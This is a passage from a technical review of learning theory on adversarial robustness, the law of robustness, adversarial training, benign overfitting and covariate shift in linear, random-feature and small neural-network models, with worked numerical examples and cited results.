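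Flipping some of the training labels made the unpenalised classifier more robust, because with enough wrong labels it could no longer fit all the perturbed examples. This contradicts the claim that more label noise always increases vulnerability, but it is consistent with the claim that fitting the noise is harmful. A well-chosen ridge penalty still gave better results than no penalty.

### Fragile networks on clustered data

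The training rule can also make a network fragile when a much more robust one would fit the same clean data. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) prove this for two-layer ReLU networks of any width in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. The inputs form k clusters in d dimensions, and all inputs in a cluster share a label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other.

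Training uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and a standard classification loss. If there are somewhat more than k examples and the training loss becomes small enough, the network approaches a solution that classifies almost all new inputs correctly. But when each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of length about √(d/k) changes nearly all of that solution's predictions.

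A more robust network exists, with one hidden unit for each cluster. Each unit has a threshold that keeps it switched off for inputs from other clusters. To change this network's prediction, an attacker needs a perturbation longer than √d/8.

Frei and colleagues explain the difference with a linear classifier that adds up the directions of all the positive centres and subtracts those of the negative ones. Suppose d is a million and there are 1,000 clusters, so each centre has length 1,000. An attacker can move an input by 1/1,000 of each centre, adding or subtracting it so that the change counts against the correct class. This perturbation has a length of only about 32, but the 1,000 small changes add up and cancel the classifier's output. In the robust network, the units for clusters other than the input's own stay off, so the changes do not add up. That network can withstand perturbations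 of length up to at least 125.

The trained ReLU networks are nonlinear, but they are sensitive to all k directions in the same way. A single perturbation, with its sign set by the input's class, changes the prediction on almost every input, for every network that this kind of training can produce.

Interpolation alone does not cause this vulnerability. When the clusters are tight, the nearest-neighbour rule also fits every training label, yet changing its predictions requires a perturbation of order √d. The same rule did very badly with noisy labels in Nikolaou's example. The theorem avoids noise by limiting the number of examples, since a huge sample would include some inputs that fall in clusters of the opposite class.

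Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved a similar result for attacks on the training points when those points are nearly at right angles. *Feature Averaging* (2024) studies gradient descent directly and finds that hidden units learn averages of several cluster centres. The resulting network is about √k times less robust than one whose units each detect a single cluster.

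### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal (2024) argue in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that a different activation function can prevent this. Their polynomial ReLU multiplies a unit's ordinary output by a power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's weights, so the unit responds much less to inputs that are poorly aligned with its weights.

The change affects what the units learn early in training, while their weights are still small. With an ordinary ReLU, all the examples that activate a unit influence it about equally, so it moves towards the average of the clusters in its class. With a cosine power of two or more, the examples closest to the unit in angle have the most influence, and the unit tends to settle on one cluster. If the centres have length 1 and there are K clusters, the averaging classifier fails at perturbations of about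 1/√K, while the classifier whose units settle on single clusters withstands perturbations of up to about 0.71, half the distance between two centres.

Min and Vidal proved these robustness limits for two idealised classifiers and conjectured that training leads to those classifiers. In their simulations with ten clusters, the trained networks closely matched the predictions. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025), they then proved that gradient flow with a polynomial ReLU finds an optimally robust classifier for data of this kind, without adversarial examples.

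The polynomial ReLU also helped on real images. Networks that classified MNIST digits as odd or even were more robust, and slightly more accurate on ordinary images, when the power was higher. But their units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement.

Even when training moves towards the most robust solution, it can be slow to get there. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a network with two hidden units and two training points, at −1 and 1. Gradient descent moves the decision boundary towards 0, the most robust position, but for almost every starting point the remaining distance shrinks only as 1/ln(t) after t steps. Halving the distance reached after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps, and halving it again takes about a trillion. This slowness may still matter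 little in practice, because a boundary that starts near 0 has little distance to cover.

### Vulnerability from limited data

In high dimensions, a linear classifier can be vulnerable simply because its weights do not point in exactly the right direction. Vilucchio and colleagues derive the probability that a consistent attack can change the prediction for a random input. For d normally distributed features of equal variance and a Euclidean attack, it is

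```
2Φ(ε √d √(1 − m²)) − 1
```

Here ε is the length of the attack relative to that of a typical input, m is the cosine of the angle between the fitted and true weights, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 784 features and m = 0.99, the classifier misclassifies 4.5 per cent of ordinary inputs, but an attack one-tenth as long as a typical input can change its prediction in about 31 per cent of cases.

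Better training can increase m but cannot bring it to 1. Vilucchio and colleagues note that when data are limited, even the best possible estimator remains slightly misaligned unless the true weights have a special structure such as sparsity. This supports the view that vulnerability has other causes, since the misalignment requires neither label noise nor interpolation.

Vilucchio and colleagues also examine overparameterisation, in a hidden-variable model similar to Ribeiro and Schön's. The attacker can change only the hidden variables, so it cannot exploit any weight that a classifier puts in feature directions those variables do not affect. They relate this to the conditions for benign overfitting. Hao and Zhang's attacker, by contrast, can also perturb the tail directions.

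The effect of adding features depends on which errors are counted. Over the range that Vilucchio and colleagues plot, more features reduced the total error under consistent attacks but slightly increased the share of inputs that the classifier got right without the attack and wrong under it. Both trends reverse when the number of features far exceeds the number of examples. The fitted weights then have almost no overlap with the true ones, so ordinary errors increase and fewer correct predictions are left to attack.

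## Whether more parameters or adversarial training restore robustness

A model with more parameters has more ways to fit the same noisy labels, and some of them may be smoother. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) estimates how many parameters a smooth fit requires. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that their result, the law of robustness, may explain why deep learning needs such large models.

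### The law of robustness

Suppose there are n training inputs with d features each, scaled so that a typical input has length 1. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise, and the model has p parameters. If its mean squared training error is below the noise variance by a fixed amount, then with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors,

```
steepest slope ≥ constant × √(nd/p)
```

About n parameters are enough to fit n labels. Fitting them with a slope that stays bounded takes about nd.

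The main assumption is that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function whose slope never exceeds L stays within about L/√d of its average for almost all inputs, where d is the input dimension. Many high-dimensional distributions have this property, including the normal distribution and the uniform distribution over a sphere or a cube. The model's parameters must also be limited in size.

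The proof first bounds the probability that one fixed function with slope at most L fits the data by luck. To fit random labels of 1 and −1, the function must equal 1 at about half of the inputs and −1 at the rest. Isoperimetry keeps its values near their average, so at least one of these two values occurs with probability at most about e^(−d/L²). The chance that the function fits all n labels is then at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but about e^p of them approximate all the others, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

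With 100,000 examples and 1,000 features, nd is 100 million. Ignoring constants, a model with a million parameters that fits the noise must have a slope of at least 10 somewhere, while one with 100 million parameters could keep its slope near 1. These figures only illustrate the scaling. With the explicit constants in Peter (2026), *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, the proven lower bound on the million-parameter model's steepest slope is at most about 0.01.

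A linear model has one parameter per feature, so p equals d and the bound is √n regardless of the number of features. This agrees with the linear worked example, where fitting the noise in 100 labels through a tail of total variance 1 produced a weight vector of length about 10.

### Large models that are not smooth

A smooth fit with about nd parameters exists. Bubeck and Sellke place a smooth bump at each training input, with a height equal to the label and a radius of 1. Specifying the bumps takes n(d + 1) numbers. On a high-dimensional sphere, a fresh input is about 1.4 away from every training input, so this model predicts zero almost everywhere and is useless. The bumps could instead correct the training errors of an accurate smooth function. The result would fit every noisy label, predict well and remain smooth.

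The law gives no reason to expect training to find such a model. In Bombari and colleagues' analysis, random-feature models remain sensitive even at sizes where the law's lower bound is trivially small. The sensitivity of their NTK models with even activations does fall as √(nd/p), the fastest rate the law allows.

The law also does not prove that a small model is easy to attack, because it concerns the steepest slope anywhere, which may occur only where inputs almost never fall. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can interpolate the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. In an extreme case, Paleka and Sanyal's interpolator on the sphere is robust even though its slope is infinite at the mislabelled training points.

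The factor d in the required size also depends on the distribution of the inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption. As Peter summarises its results, the lower bound for arbitrary bounded inputs becomes about √(n/p), which large models satisfy easily. Peter studies an intermediate case, where extreme values are more common than isoperimetry allows. The original bound still holds there if p is at most roughly a constant times n. For larger models, Peter's bound is weaker, and a slope near 1 requires only about n√d parameters, or 3 million in the example above. Peter constructs inputs for which the bound does weaken in this way, but only for extremely large models.

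Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with earlier experiments on adversarially trained networks, in a discussion they call highly speculative. On MNIST, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10 to about 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95 per cent at 3 million. If the 60,000 training images have an effective dimension of 15 to 150, nd is between 1 and 9 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had at most about a billion.

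The MNIST estimate is much closer to the experimental results than the classical rule of one parameter per example. But the effective dimension is a guess with a tenfold range. The experiments also limited the change to each pixel, whereas the law concerns Euclidean distance, and they measured accuracy under attack instead of slope.

### The curse of overparameterisation

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, find that larger models can be less robust. They study random-feature models with N units, whose output weights are fitted by adversarial training with perturbations of Euclidean length ε. The inputs are d-dimensional standard normal vectors, and the labels are a linear function of the inputs, with weights of norm 1, plus noise. They derive an exact formula for adversarial risk when N, d and the sample size n grow in proportion.

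When the attack size ε is close to zero, infinitely large models have the lowest risk. But for larger attacks, up to ε = 0.5, with clean labels and three training examples per input dimension, adversarial risk is lowest when the number of units is finite and somewhat above the number of training examples. Adding more units then raises the risk. In one setting with ε = 0.1 and at least 100 examples per dimension, every increase in model size raises the risk.

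For ε of 1 or more, the trained model, whatever its size, does worse than one that always predicts zero. Hassani and Javanmard find this somewhat surprising, but even the true function does no better than predicting zero under attacks this strong, because a perturbation of length 1 can shift its value by 1, which is as much as that value typically varies.

These findings are consistent with the law of robustness, which applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level. Hassani and Javanmard point out that a small model can have a low slope because it leaves the noise unfitted. Adversarial training may even favour leaving it unfitted, since it minimises the error over a ball around each training input, and an exact fit at the centre may add too much error elsewhere in the ball.

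A lower bound on the slope can also fall while the actual risk rises. Hassani and Javanmard's inputs have length about √d, so their perturbations have length ε/√d on the law's scale. A slope of √(nd/N) turns such a perturbation into an output shift of ε√(n/N). Using 100 times as many units therefore makes the smallest shift the law allows ten times smaller. Whether a trained model comes near that minimum depends on the model and the training method, and random-feature models trained in the ordinary way don't come near it.

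Experiments on real networks do not settle whether larger networks are more robust. Bubeck and Sellke cite several experiments in which they were much more robust. Hassani and Javanmard cite another experiment in which wider networks had lower test error but often became less stable under perturbation.

### Adversarial training in linear regression

In overparameterised linear regression, adversarial training with small perturbations changes nothing. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, up to a threshold, it returns exactly the minimum-norm interpolator. For Euclidean attacks, their formula for the threshold reduces to

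```
‖θ̂‖ / (n × largest |aᵢ|)
```

where θ̂ is the interpolator's weight vector and aᵢ is the multiple of training input i that it contains. In the linear worked example, ‖θ̂‖ is about 9.8, and the largest of the 100 multiples is typically about 2.7, so the threshold is about 0.04.

Above the threshold, the adversarially trained model no longer fits every label exactly. The minimum-norm interpolator has the lowest adversarial training loss of all interpolators, so in this setting adversarial training can achieve a lower loss only by leaving some training error.

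Sabelli (2026) reaches a compatible result in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* for adversarial training that uses each example only once. If this training converges for a linear model with squared error, the final weights solve a ridge regression whose penalty depends on the perturbation length and the step size. Adversarial training then works much like the explicit ridge penalty that removed most of the vulnerability in the worked example.

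### Classifiers that fit flipped labels and resist attack

Classification is more favourable, because a classifier only has to put each training example on the side of the boundary that its label indicates. Chen and colleagues study two classes centred at μ and −μ in d dimensions, with independent noise in every direction. They assume that the share η of wrong labels is below a small constant, and that d exceeds a constant times both n² log n and n‖μ‖². They also assume that the perturbations are shorter than a fixed constant and small enough for some linear classifier to fit all the perturbed training examples.

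Under these conditions, the adversarial error of an adversarially trained linear classifier approaches η, the lowest possible error, as d grows, provided ‖μ‖ grows faster than d^(1/4) but no faster than √d.

A numerical example shows how a classifier can fit wrong labels and remain robust. Suppose there are 100 training examples in 100,000 dimensions, with ‖μ‖ = 30, noise of variance 1 in each direction and 10 flipped labels. The first step of gradient descent adds the inputs labelled positive and subtracts those labelled negative. The 10 flipped examples cancel 10 correct ones, leaving 80, so the class centres contribute a vector of length 80 × 30 = 2,400. The input noise contributes a vector of length about 3,160, nearly perpendicular to the first.

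The resulting boundary is about 18 from a typical fresh input, which lies on the correct side. It is about 7 from a typical mislabelled training input, which lies on the side of its wrong label because the input's own noise is part of the weight vector and outweighs the effect of the class centre. An attack of length 4, a little over 1 per cent of an input's length, therefore changes hardly any predictions. The classifier fits all 100 labels even under attack, and its adversarial error on fresh data is about 10 per cent, the same as the share of flipped labels.

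Fitting the flipped labels reduces robustness slightly. With clean labels, the distance from a fresh input to the boundary would be about 21 instead of 18, and with the ideal boundary it would be 30. Most of the shortfall from 30 comes from learning the direction of μ from only 100 noisy inputs.

In Chen and colleagues' simulations, with 50 training examples and 10 per cent of labels flipped, both ordinary and adversarial error fell to 10 per cent as the dimension d grew when ‖μ‖ was d^0.3 or d^0.4. When ‖μ‖ was d^0.2, both errors eventually rose. Overfitting is therefore harmless only if the distance between the classes grows quickly enough with d.

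Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, object that Chen and colleagues do not prove that their classifier has a small training error under attack, although it had no training error in the simulations. They prove that this error is small for two-layer networks on similar data. Their noise model also allows label flips that depend on one another. As before, d must exceed a constant times n² log n, and the share of wrong labels must be below a small constant.

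The network in their theorem fits every perturbed training example, and its ordinary test error is close to the share of wrong labels. This holds even if the perturbations used in training are as long as μ. For the error under attack to be close to that share as well, the perturbation length must be at most a constant times

```
‖μ‖ × √(n‖μ‖²/d)
```

In the numerical example, this expression is about 28, though the unspecified constant could make the actual limit much lower. No classifier can resist perturbations of length ‖μ‖ or more, because the attacker can then move both class centres to the same point, making the error at least 50 per cent. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, which again had 10 per cent of labels flipped, the network's loss on perturbed training examples went to zero and its error on fresh data under attack settled near 10 per cent.

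### Vision transformers

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to a simplified vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how much attention to give each one. In the paper's data model, one patch contains a signal that determines the class, and the others contain random noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is defined here as the signal's length divided by the length of a noise patch.

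They find three ranges of perturbation size, measured per patch:

| Perturbation length τ | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Up to about ‖μ‖/log h, where h is the width of the attention layer | The model learns to attend to the signal patch, much as in ordinary training |
| From there up to a constant times ‖μ‖ | Attention stays nearly uniform, and the model behaves like a linear one |
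| ‖μ‖ or more | No classifier has an error under attack below 25 per cent |

In the first two ranges, the loss on perturbed training examples can be as small as desired, and the test error under attack is at most e^(−C × d × SNR² × (1 − τ/‖μ‖)²), where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and C is a constant. The first range requires the number of examples times SNR² to be at least a constant. The second requires this product to be much larger, and training takes longer by a factor equal to the number of patches.

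This theorem assumes a data model in which every label is correct, so it is not evidence that adversarial training makes label noise harmless. The "noise" that the transformer can memorise consists of irrelevant patches. Zhang and colleagues call overfitting benign when a model reaches almost zero training loss and still predicts well, which is a weaker condition than fitting wrong labels without harm.

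### Robust overfitting in deep networks

In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter reported robust overfitting in deep networks trained on real images. According to Wang and colleagues, the loss on adversarially perturbed test images began to rise after the first reduction in the learning rate, while the loss on perturbed training images kept falling.

*Towards Understanding Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) gives learning curves for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with an attacker that could change each pixel by up to 8/255. Test accuracy was above 80 per cent on unperturbed images but only close to 50 per cent under attack. The paper describes this as a weak version of benign overfitting because the networks still predict well on unperturbed images. Testing only on those images would therefore miss much of the problem.

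Early stopping reduces the loss of robustness. Bubeck and Sellke point out that their law does not apply to a model that stops training once its error reaches the noise level, and they regard the 2020 experiments as confirmation. Such a model does not interpolate its training data, so the success of early stopping supports the view that fitting the last of the data harms robustness.

Robust overfitting has remained a concern. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Gopal and others that retrains only selected layers of a vision transformer to reduce it. In July 2026, Sabelli still described adversarial training as more sensitive than ordinary training to the learning rate, training length and early stopping. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, longer training reliably improved accuracy under attack only when both the signal-to-noise ratio and the number of examples were large enough.

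Wang and colleagues say robust overfitting doesn't contradict their theorem, because the theorem covers only a particular kind of data and limits the size of the perturbation. They cite experiments in which adversarial training with small perturbations did not overfit. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* argues that the perturbations themselves create label noise. This fits those experiments, since larger perturbations would create more noise. The 2026 experiments on hard examples suggest that wrong labels in the original data may add to the effect.

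The theorems and the experiments differ much more in the number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each. For 50,000 examples, n² log n is about 27 billion, so the theorems for linear classifiers and two-layer networks would require millions of times more dimensions than the images have. The transformer theorem requires on the order of n⁴ dimensions or more. With that many dimensions, the noise in different inputs is nearly orthogonal, so fitting one wrong label barely affects other predictions. Real photographs share edges, textures and backgrounds, so fitting a wrong label is more likely to change predictions for similar images.

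The theorems also assume that a single direction or patch separates the classes, and that the attack is small compared with that signal. A class of photographs has no single centre, and some lie much closer to another class than others do. A perturbation that is small for most images may therefore be large for those near another class, and the guarantees would fail for those images first.

The simulations that agree with the theorems use very small training sets. Chen and colleagues used 50 examples, Wang and colleagues 100, and Zhang and colleagues at most 22 in their synthetic tests. Wang and colleagues report the same trends on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues report them on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, but they added random noise to the real images to imitate their data model, which makes those tests less informative about ordinary photographs.

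## Covariate shift in linear models that fit noise

Weights that leave a model open to attack may do little harm under covariate shift, unless the new inputs vary much more in the directions that store the fitted noise. An attacker chooses each perturbation to exploit the fitted model, but inputs usually shift for unrelated reasons. If a hospital starts to treat older patients, for example, the change in their measurements has nothing to do with the errors in the hospital's software.

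### Target risk, direction by direction

Target risk has the same formula as standard risk, except that each multiplier λᵢ, the variance of the training (source) inputs along direction i, becomes λ′ᵢ, the variance of the new (target) inputs along that direction. Covariate shift changes only these multipliers, unlike the covariance change that Imanov and colleagues constructed, which applied to both training and test inputs and so also changed the fitted weights.

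Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, split the expected target risk of the minimum-norm interpolator into two parts. One is the error that the interpolator would make with clean labels, and the other comes from the label noise it fits. (They add a further term for cases in which the relation between input and label changes as well.)

The first part arises even without label noise. The interpolator loses nearly all the signal in the tail, and this loss matters more if the new inputs vary more there. The worked example has no tail signal, so this part stays very small.

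The noise part follows from how the interpolator stores noise. In a head direction, it estimates the weight about as well as least squares would, so the noise gives that weight a variance of about σ²/(nλᵢ). In a tail direction, the n corrections, each scaled by 1/γ, give the weight a variance of about nσ²λᵢ/γ², where γ is again the total tail variance. Multiplying by the new variances gives

```
noise cost ≈ σ² [ (1/n) × Σ λ′ᵢ/λᵢ over the head  +  (n/γ²) × Σ λ′ᵢλᵢ over the tail ]
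```

Mallinar and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match this formula up to constant factors when the source tail is long enough. The lower bound holds even if the source data do not meet the conditions for benign overfitting. The proofs assume a linear true function, inputs built from independent components, and source and target inputs that are uncorrelated along the same directions.

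### Beneficial and malignant shifts

Suppose a shift multiplies every head variance by a and every tail variance by b. The noise cost then changes from σ²(k/n + n/R_k) to about

```
σ² (a × k/n + b × n/R_k)
```

Mallinar and colleagues call a shift that lowers the excess risk beneficial and one that raises it malignant. The excess risk from noise falls if a and b are both below 1 and rises if both are above 1. If one is above 1 and the other below, the result depends on which term changes more. The table gives the formula's values, ignoring constants, for 60 training examples, 10 head directions and noise of variance 1.

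| Equal tail directions | No shift | Head doubled, tail cut to a tenth | Head halved, tail doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 1.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

With 100 tail directions, most of the error from noise comes from the tail, so cutting the tail variance helps even though the head variance doubles. With 10,000, the tail adds almost no error and only the head matters, so the same shift is malignant. The shift goes from beneficial to malignant at about 324 tail directions. Mallinar and colleagues found such a reversal in simulations with these values of n, k, a and b.

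They call a model mildly overparameterised if the tail term changes more, and severely overparameterised if the head term changes more. A severely overparameterised interpolator responds to a shift much like ordinary least squares on the head directions alone. In the mild regime, the total variance of the inputs can be a poor guide to the error from noise. In their simulation the tail variances were tiny, so doubling the head variances nearly doubled the total, yet the error from noise could still fall.

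Whether overparameterisation counts as "mild" or "severe" depends on the shift as well as the model. In the worked example, a shift that changes only the tail changes only the tail term, and the model counts as mildly overparameterised. This is true even though R_k is 1,000 times the number of training examples, which sounds severe.

### A thousandfold rise in tail variance

Suppose the variance of every tail direction in the worked example rises from 0.00001 to 0.01, while the head stays the same. The interpolator's squared tail weights sum to about 95, so their contribution to the risk rises from about 0.001 to 95 × 0.01, or 0.95. The squared tail weights of the ridge model with a total regularisation of 10 sum to only about 0.95, so they add about 0.01 after the shift.

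| Model | Training examples | Standard risk | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolator | 100 | 0.053 | 1.00 |
| Ridge, total regularisation 10 | 100 | 0.052 | 0.06 |
| Always predicts zero | none | 1 | 1 |
| Interpolator | 1,000 | 0.015 | 10 |
| Ridge, total regularisation 56 | 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.01 |

After the shift, the interpolator is no better than a model that always predicts zero, while the ridge model is nearly as good as before.

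This shift is enormous, though. The typical length of an input rises from 2.4 to about 32, and the tail now accounts for 99.5 per cent of the squared length, so measuring the length of a single new input would reveal the shift. It is less obvious in any one direction, because the standard deviation of each tail direction rises from 0.003 to 0.1, which is still only a tenth of a head direction's. A tenfold rise in tail variance would add only about 0.01 to the interpolator's risk but would raise the typical length from 2.4 to 3.9.

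In the same example, an adversarial perturbation of length 0.1 changed predictions by about as much as the shift did. Under the shift, the tail parts must be about 300 times as long to do this, because they point in random directions and most of their effects on the prediction cancel.

### How more overparameterisation helps

Mallinar and colleagues prove that the error from fitting noise still goes to zero under a shift if a grows more slowly than n/k and b grows more slowly than R_k/n. In the worked example R_k/n is 1,000, so the interpolator can tolerate at most about a thousandfold rise in tail variance. With a million tail directions and the same total source variance, R_k/n would be 10,000, and the same rise would add about 0.1 to the error instead of 0.95.

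In this sense, more overparameterisation makes the interpolator more robust. The benefit applies only to shifts in the tail, because the head term does not depend on R_k. It also doesn't extend to adversarial attacks, because spreading the tail variance over more directions does not shorten the weight vector.

More training examples have the opposite effect if the tail stays the same. With 1,000 examples, R_k/n falls to 100 and the interpolator's target risk rises to 10. A larger ridge penalty prevents this rise in risk.

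### Blurred and noisy photographs

Mallinar and colleagues tested these predictions by fitting linear interpolators to a two-class version of CIFAR-10 and evaluating them on CIFAR-10C, which contains corrupted copies of the test images. Blurring lowered the variance of the images because it averages neighbouring pixels, which removes fine detail. Adding random pixel noise raised the variance in the tail.

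The interpolators were more accurate on blurred images than on the originals, and less accurate on noisy ones. Making the models more overparameterised improved accuracy on both blurred and noisy images. Blurring helps even though it removes information, because a linear interpolator has learned little from fine detail except noise.

They also applied both corruptions to the same images, which lowered the variance in the head and raised it in the tail. In the severely overparameterised case the interpolator still became more accurate, while in the mildly overparameterised case the additional tail variance hurt it. Both results match the theory. (The paper's text assigns 500 training images to the mild case and 2,000 to the severe one. This seems to be the wrong way round, since fewer examples make a model of fixed size more overparameterised.)

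These tests are useful because real images break two of the theory's assumptions. The corruptions change the directions in which the images vary, and the class of a photograph is not a linear function of its pixels. This nonlinearity also makes the tests weaker evidence about label noise, because an interpolator has to fit the part of each label that no linear function can explain, and it uses the tail to do so, just as it does to fit annotators' mistakes.

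### Input dimension and network width

Mallinar and colleagues also trained three-layer ReLU networks on synthetic data until the networks almost interpolated the noisy labels, varying the number of input features, p, and the width of the hidden layers.

When p was greater than the number of training examples, the networks behaved like linear interpolators. Shifts classified as beneficial in the theory lowered their error, and malignant shifts raised it. When p was smaller, both kinds of shift raised the error, although malignant shifts raised it more. Network width made no qualitative difference in either case, even though wider networks have more parameters.

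They observed the second pattern again in ResNets trained to interpolate CIFAR-10, where the training images far outnumber the values in each image. Having many parameters is therefore a poor substitute for having many input dimensions in this theory. Linear regression cannot separate the two because it has one weight per input feature. Deep networks usually have many parameters but fewer input dimensions than training examples.

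### Shifts in arbitrary directions

Tang and colleagues remove the assumption that source and target inputs vary along the same directions. Their upper bound holds for any target distribution with finite variance. It multiplies the head term k/n by an average ratio of target to source variance, which generalises a, and it multiplies the tail term n/R_k by

```
tr(Σ_S Σ_T) / tr(Σ_S²)
```

Here Σ_S and Σ_T are the source and target covariances of the tail, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the source tail has equal variance in every direction, this factor is the target's total tail variance divided by the source's.

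The source tail must be long and even for overfitting to be benign, but the target tail can have any shape, and only its total variance affects the error from fitted noise. In the worked example, the shifted inputs have a total tail variance of 1,000. Concentrating it in ten directions of variance 100 would leave the expected error from fitted noise at 0.95. This is because the interpolator spreads the noise it fits evenly over the tail, so any ten directions contain a proportional share.

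This argument assumes that the new directions are unrelated to the training sample. If the new variance lay exactly along the fitted tail weights, a variance of 0.01 in that single direction would increase the error as much as a variance of 0.01 in each of the 100,000 directions. A natural shift is very unlikely to align this way, but an attacker looks for this alignment.

The bound on the signal error also depends on the largest target variance in the tail, but it multiplies that variance by n/r_k, which is small when the source tail is long. The theorem also requires a minimum number of training examples, from about k if the head variances do not change to about k³ if the target inputs vary mostly along a single head direction.

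In simulations with 10 head directions and n² tail directions, Tang and colleagues increased the shift factor for the tail from 5 to 25 and then 100. Target risk rose with each increase, but it still fell roughly as 1/n when they added training data. They obtained the same rate when they shifted the head by similar factors.

### When ridge regression is slow

A ridge penalty removes most of the damage in the worked example, but Tang and colleagues construct a case in which no penalty works well. The source inputs have variance 1 in k head directions and, ignoring constants, variance 1/√n in √n tail directions. The true weights lie entirely in the head. If the target inputs do not vary in the tail, ridge regression with a penalty of √n has an excess risk of order 1/n. The difficulty arises when the target inputs instead have variance 1 in every direction.

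This happens because ridge regression applies the same penalty to all directions. If the noise variance and squared signal norm are both 1 and the penalty is s, noise gives each tail weight a variance of about √n/(√n + s)². The target error counts each of these variances with a multiplier of 1, so the √n tail weights together add n/(√n + s)² to it. When s = √n, this is a quarter for any n.

Suppressing the tail noise therefore requires a much larger penalty, and the error from noise is then about n/s². But the penalty also shrinks the head weights, which adds an error of about (s/n)². The sum is smallest when s is about n^(3/4), where both terms are about 1/√n. Tang and colleagues prove that no choice of penalty gives a faster rate.

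Principal component regression does better. It finds the k directions in which the training inputs vary most, then runs ordinary least squares on those directions alone. This leaves the head weights unpenalised and excludes the tail. The method's excess risk comes from the usual error of order k/n in estimating k weights and from error in finding the directions. Because the head variances are much larger than the tail variances, the second error is also of order 1/n in this case.

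Ignoring constants, with 10,000 examples and 10 head directions, the excess risk is about 0.02 for the best ridge model and 0.002 for principal component regression. In Tang and colleagues' simulations, the risk fell as n^(−0.99) for principal component regression and as n^(−0.48) for ridge regression with a penalty of n^(3/4), the best of the four they tried.

This case does not involve interpolation. The data vary in only about k + √n directions, fewer than the number of examples, so even least squares without a penalty would leave some training error. The case shows that a model can be fragile under shift without fitting all the noise in its training data, and that a ridge penalty is an imperfect remedy.

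In the worked example, the directions that principal component regression finds would also have a small tail component, about 1 per cent of their squared length, because each direction combines 100 training inputs whose head components reinforce one another while their tail components do not. The fitted tail weights would have a squared norm of about 0.01, compared with 95 for the interpolator, and even the thousandfold shift would increase the error by only about 0.0001.

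The method's advantages depend on a clear gap between head and tail and on a signal that lies mainly in the head. The method also requires choosing k, which the gap makes easy in the worked example. But when variances fall off gradually, Hao and Zhang's objection to cutting off the tail applies.

### Wider models under shift

Two theories of random-feature models give a more favourable picture of overparameterisation. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) assumes normally distributed inputs and a linear true function whose weights are random with equal variance in every direction. The numbers of examples, input features and hidden units grow in proportion to one another.

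Tripuraneni and colleagues call one shift harder than another if it moves variance from directions with high variance in training to directions with low variance, without reducing the total. If the total variance stays the same and the label noise is not too large, a harder shift always increases the error. Once a model without a ridge penalty has more hidden units than training examples, adding units lowers the error on both source and target inputs and narrows the gap between the two errors.

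As the width changes, the two errors follow a straight line:

```
target error = constant + slope × source error
```

The slope is at least 1 for a hard shift and at most 1 for an easy one, again if the total variance stays the same. In the paper's formulas, the slope doesn't depend on the label noise, but the constant can. So improving a model by widening it moves it along a line, while changing the amount of noise in its training labels can move the line.

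The overfitting in this theory is not benign, because the excess risk does not go to zero as the numbers of examples and input features grow in proportion. Widening the model can remove only the errors due to having a finite number of random features, because an infinitely wide model makes the same errors as linear ridge regression with an additional penalty from the nonlinear activation.

Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, reach a compatible result for source data that do allow benign overfitting. They study minimum-norm interpolation with m random ReLU features and p input features. The shift adds a random vector to each input, independently of the input and the label noise, and the true function stays the same. As the training set grows, standard risk goes to zero, but the worst target risk over the allowed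 shifts stays above a constant times

```
σ² τ (p/m + share of the total variance in the tail)
```

where τ measures the strength of the shift. Using more hidden units shrinks p/m but leaves the other term unchanged. Averaging K independently trained models also reduces the part that depends on p/m, with diminishing returns as K grows, and hardly helps if the models are already very wide.

This constant risk does not contradict Mallinar and colleagues' condition for robustness. Hao and colleagues allow shifts that multiply the head variances by up to about n/k on average, which is the rate at which that condition fails. They too attribute the contrast with adversarial attacks to the fact that a natural shift does not depend on the training data.

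Their assumptions require at least n⁴ input features for n examples, which is a trillion features for 1,000 examples. The simulations are much smaller, with 40 examples and 40 input features, and the label noise has a standard deviation of only 0.005. With so little noise, the improvement from wider models probably has more to do with how they extrapolate the signal than with the noise they fit.

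Hao and colleagues also provide some evidence about the size of real shifts. They passed images from DomainNet, which contains photographs, sketches, clip art and other styles, through a pretrained network and compared the variances of the resulting features. The variances differed substantially between styles, especially several of the largest. However, they ranked the variances separately for each style, so the comparison does not show whether the drawings vary more in directions where the photographs hardly varied, which determines how much error the fitted noise adds.

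### The best penalty after a shift

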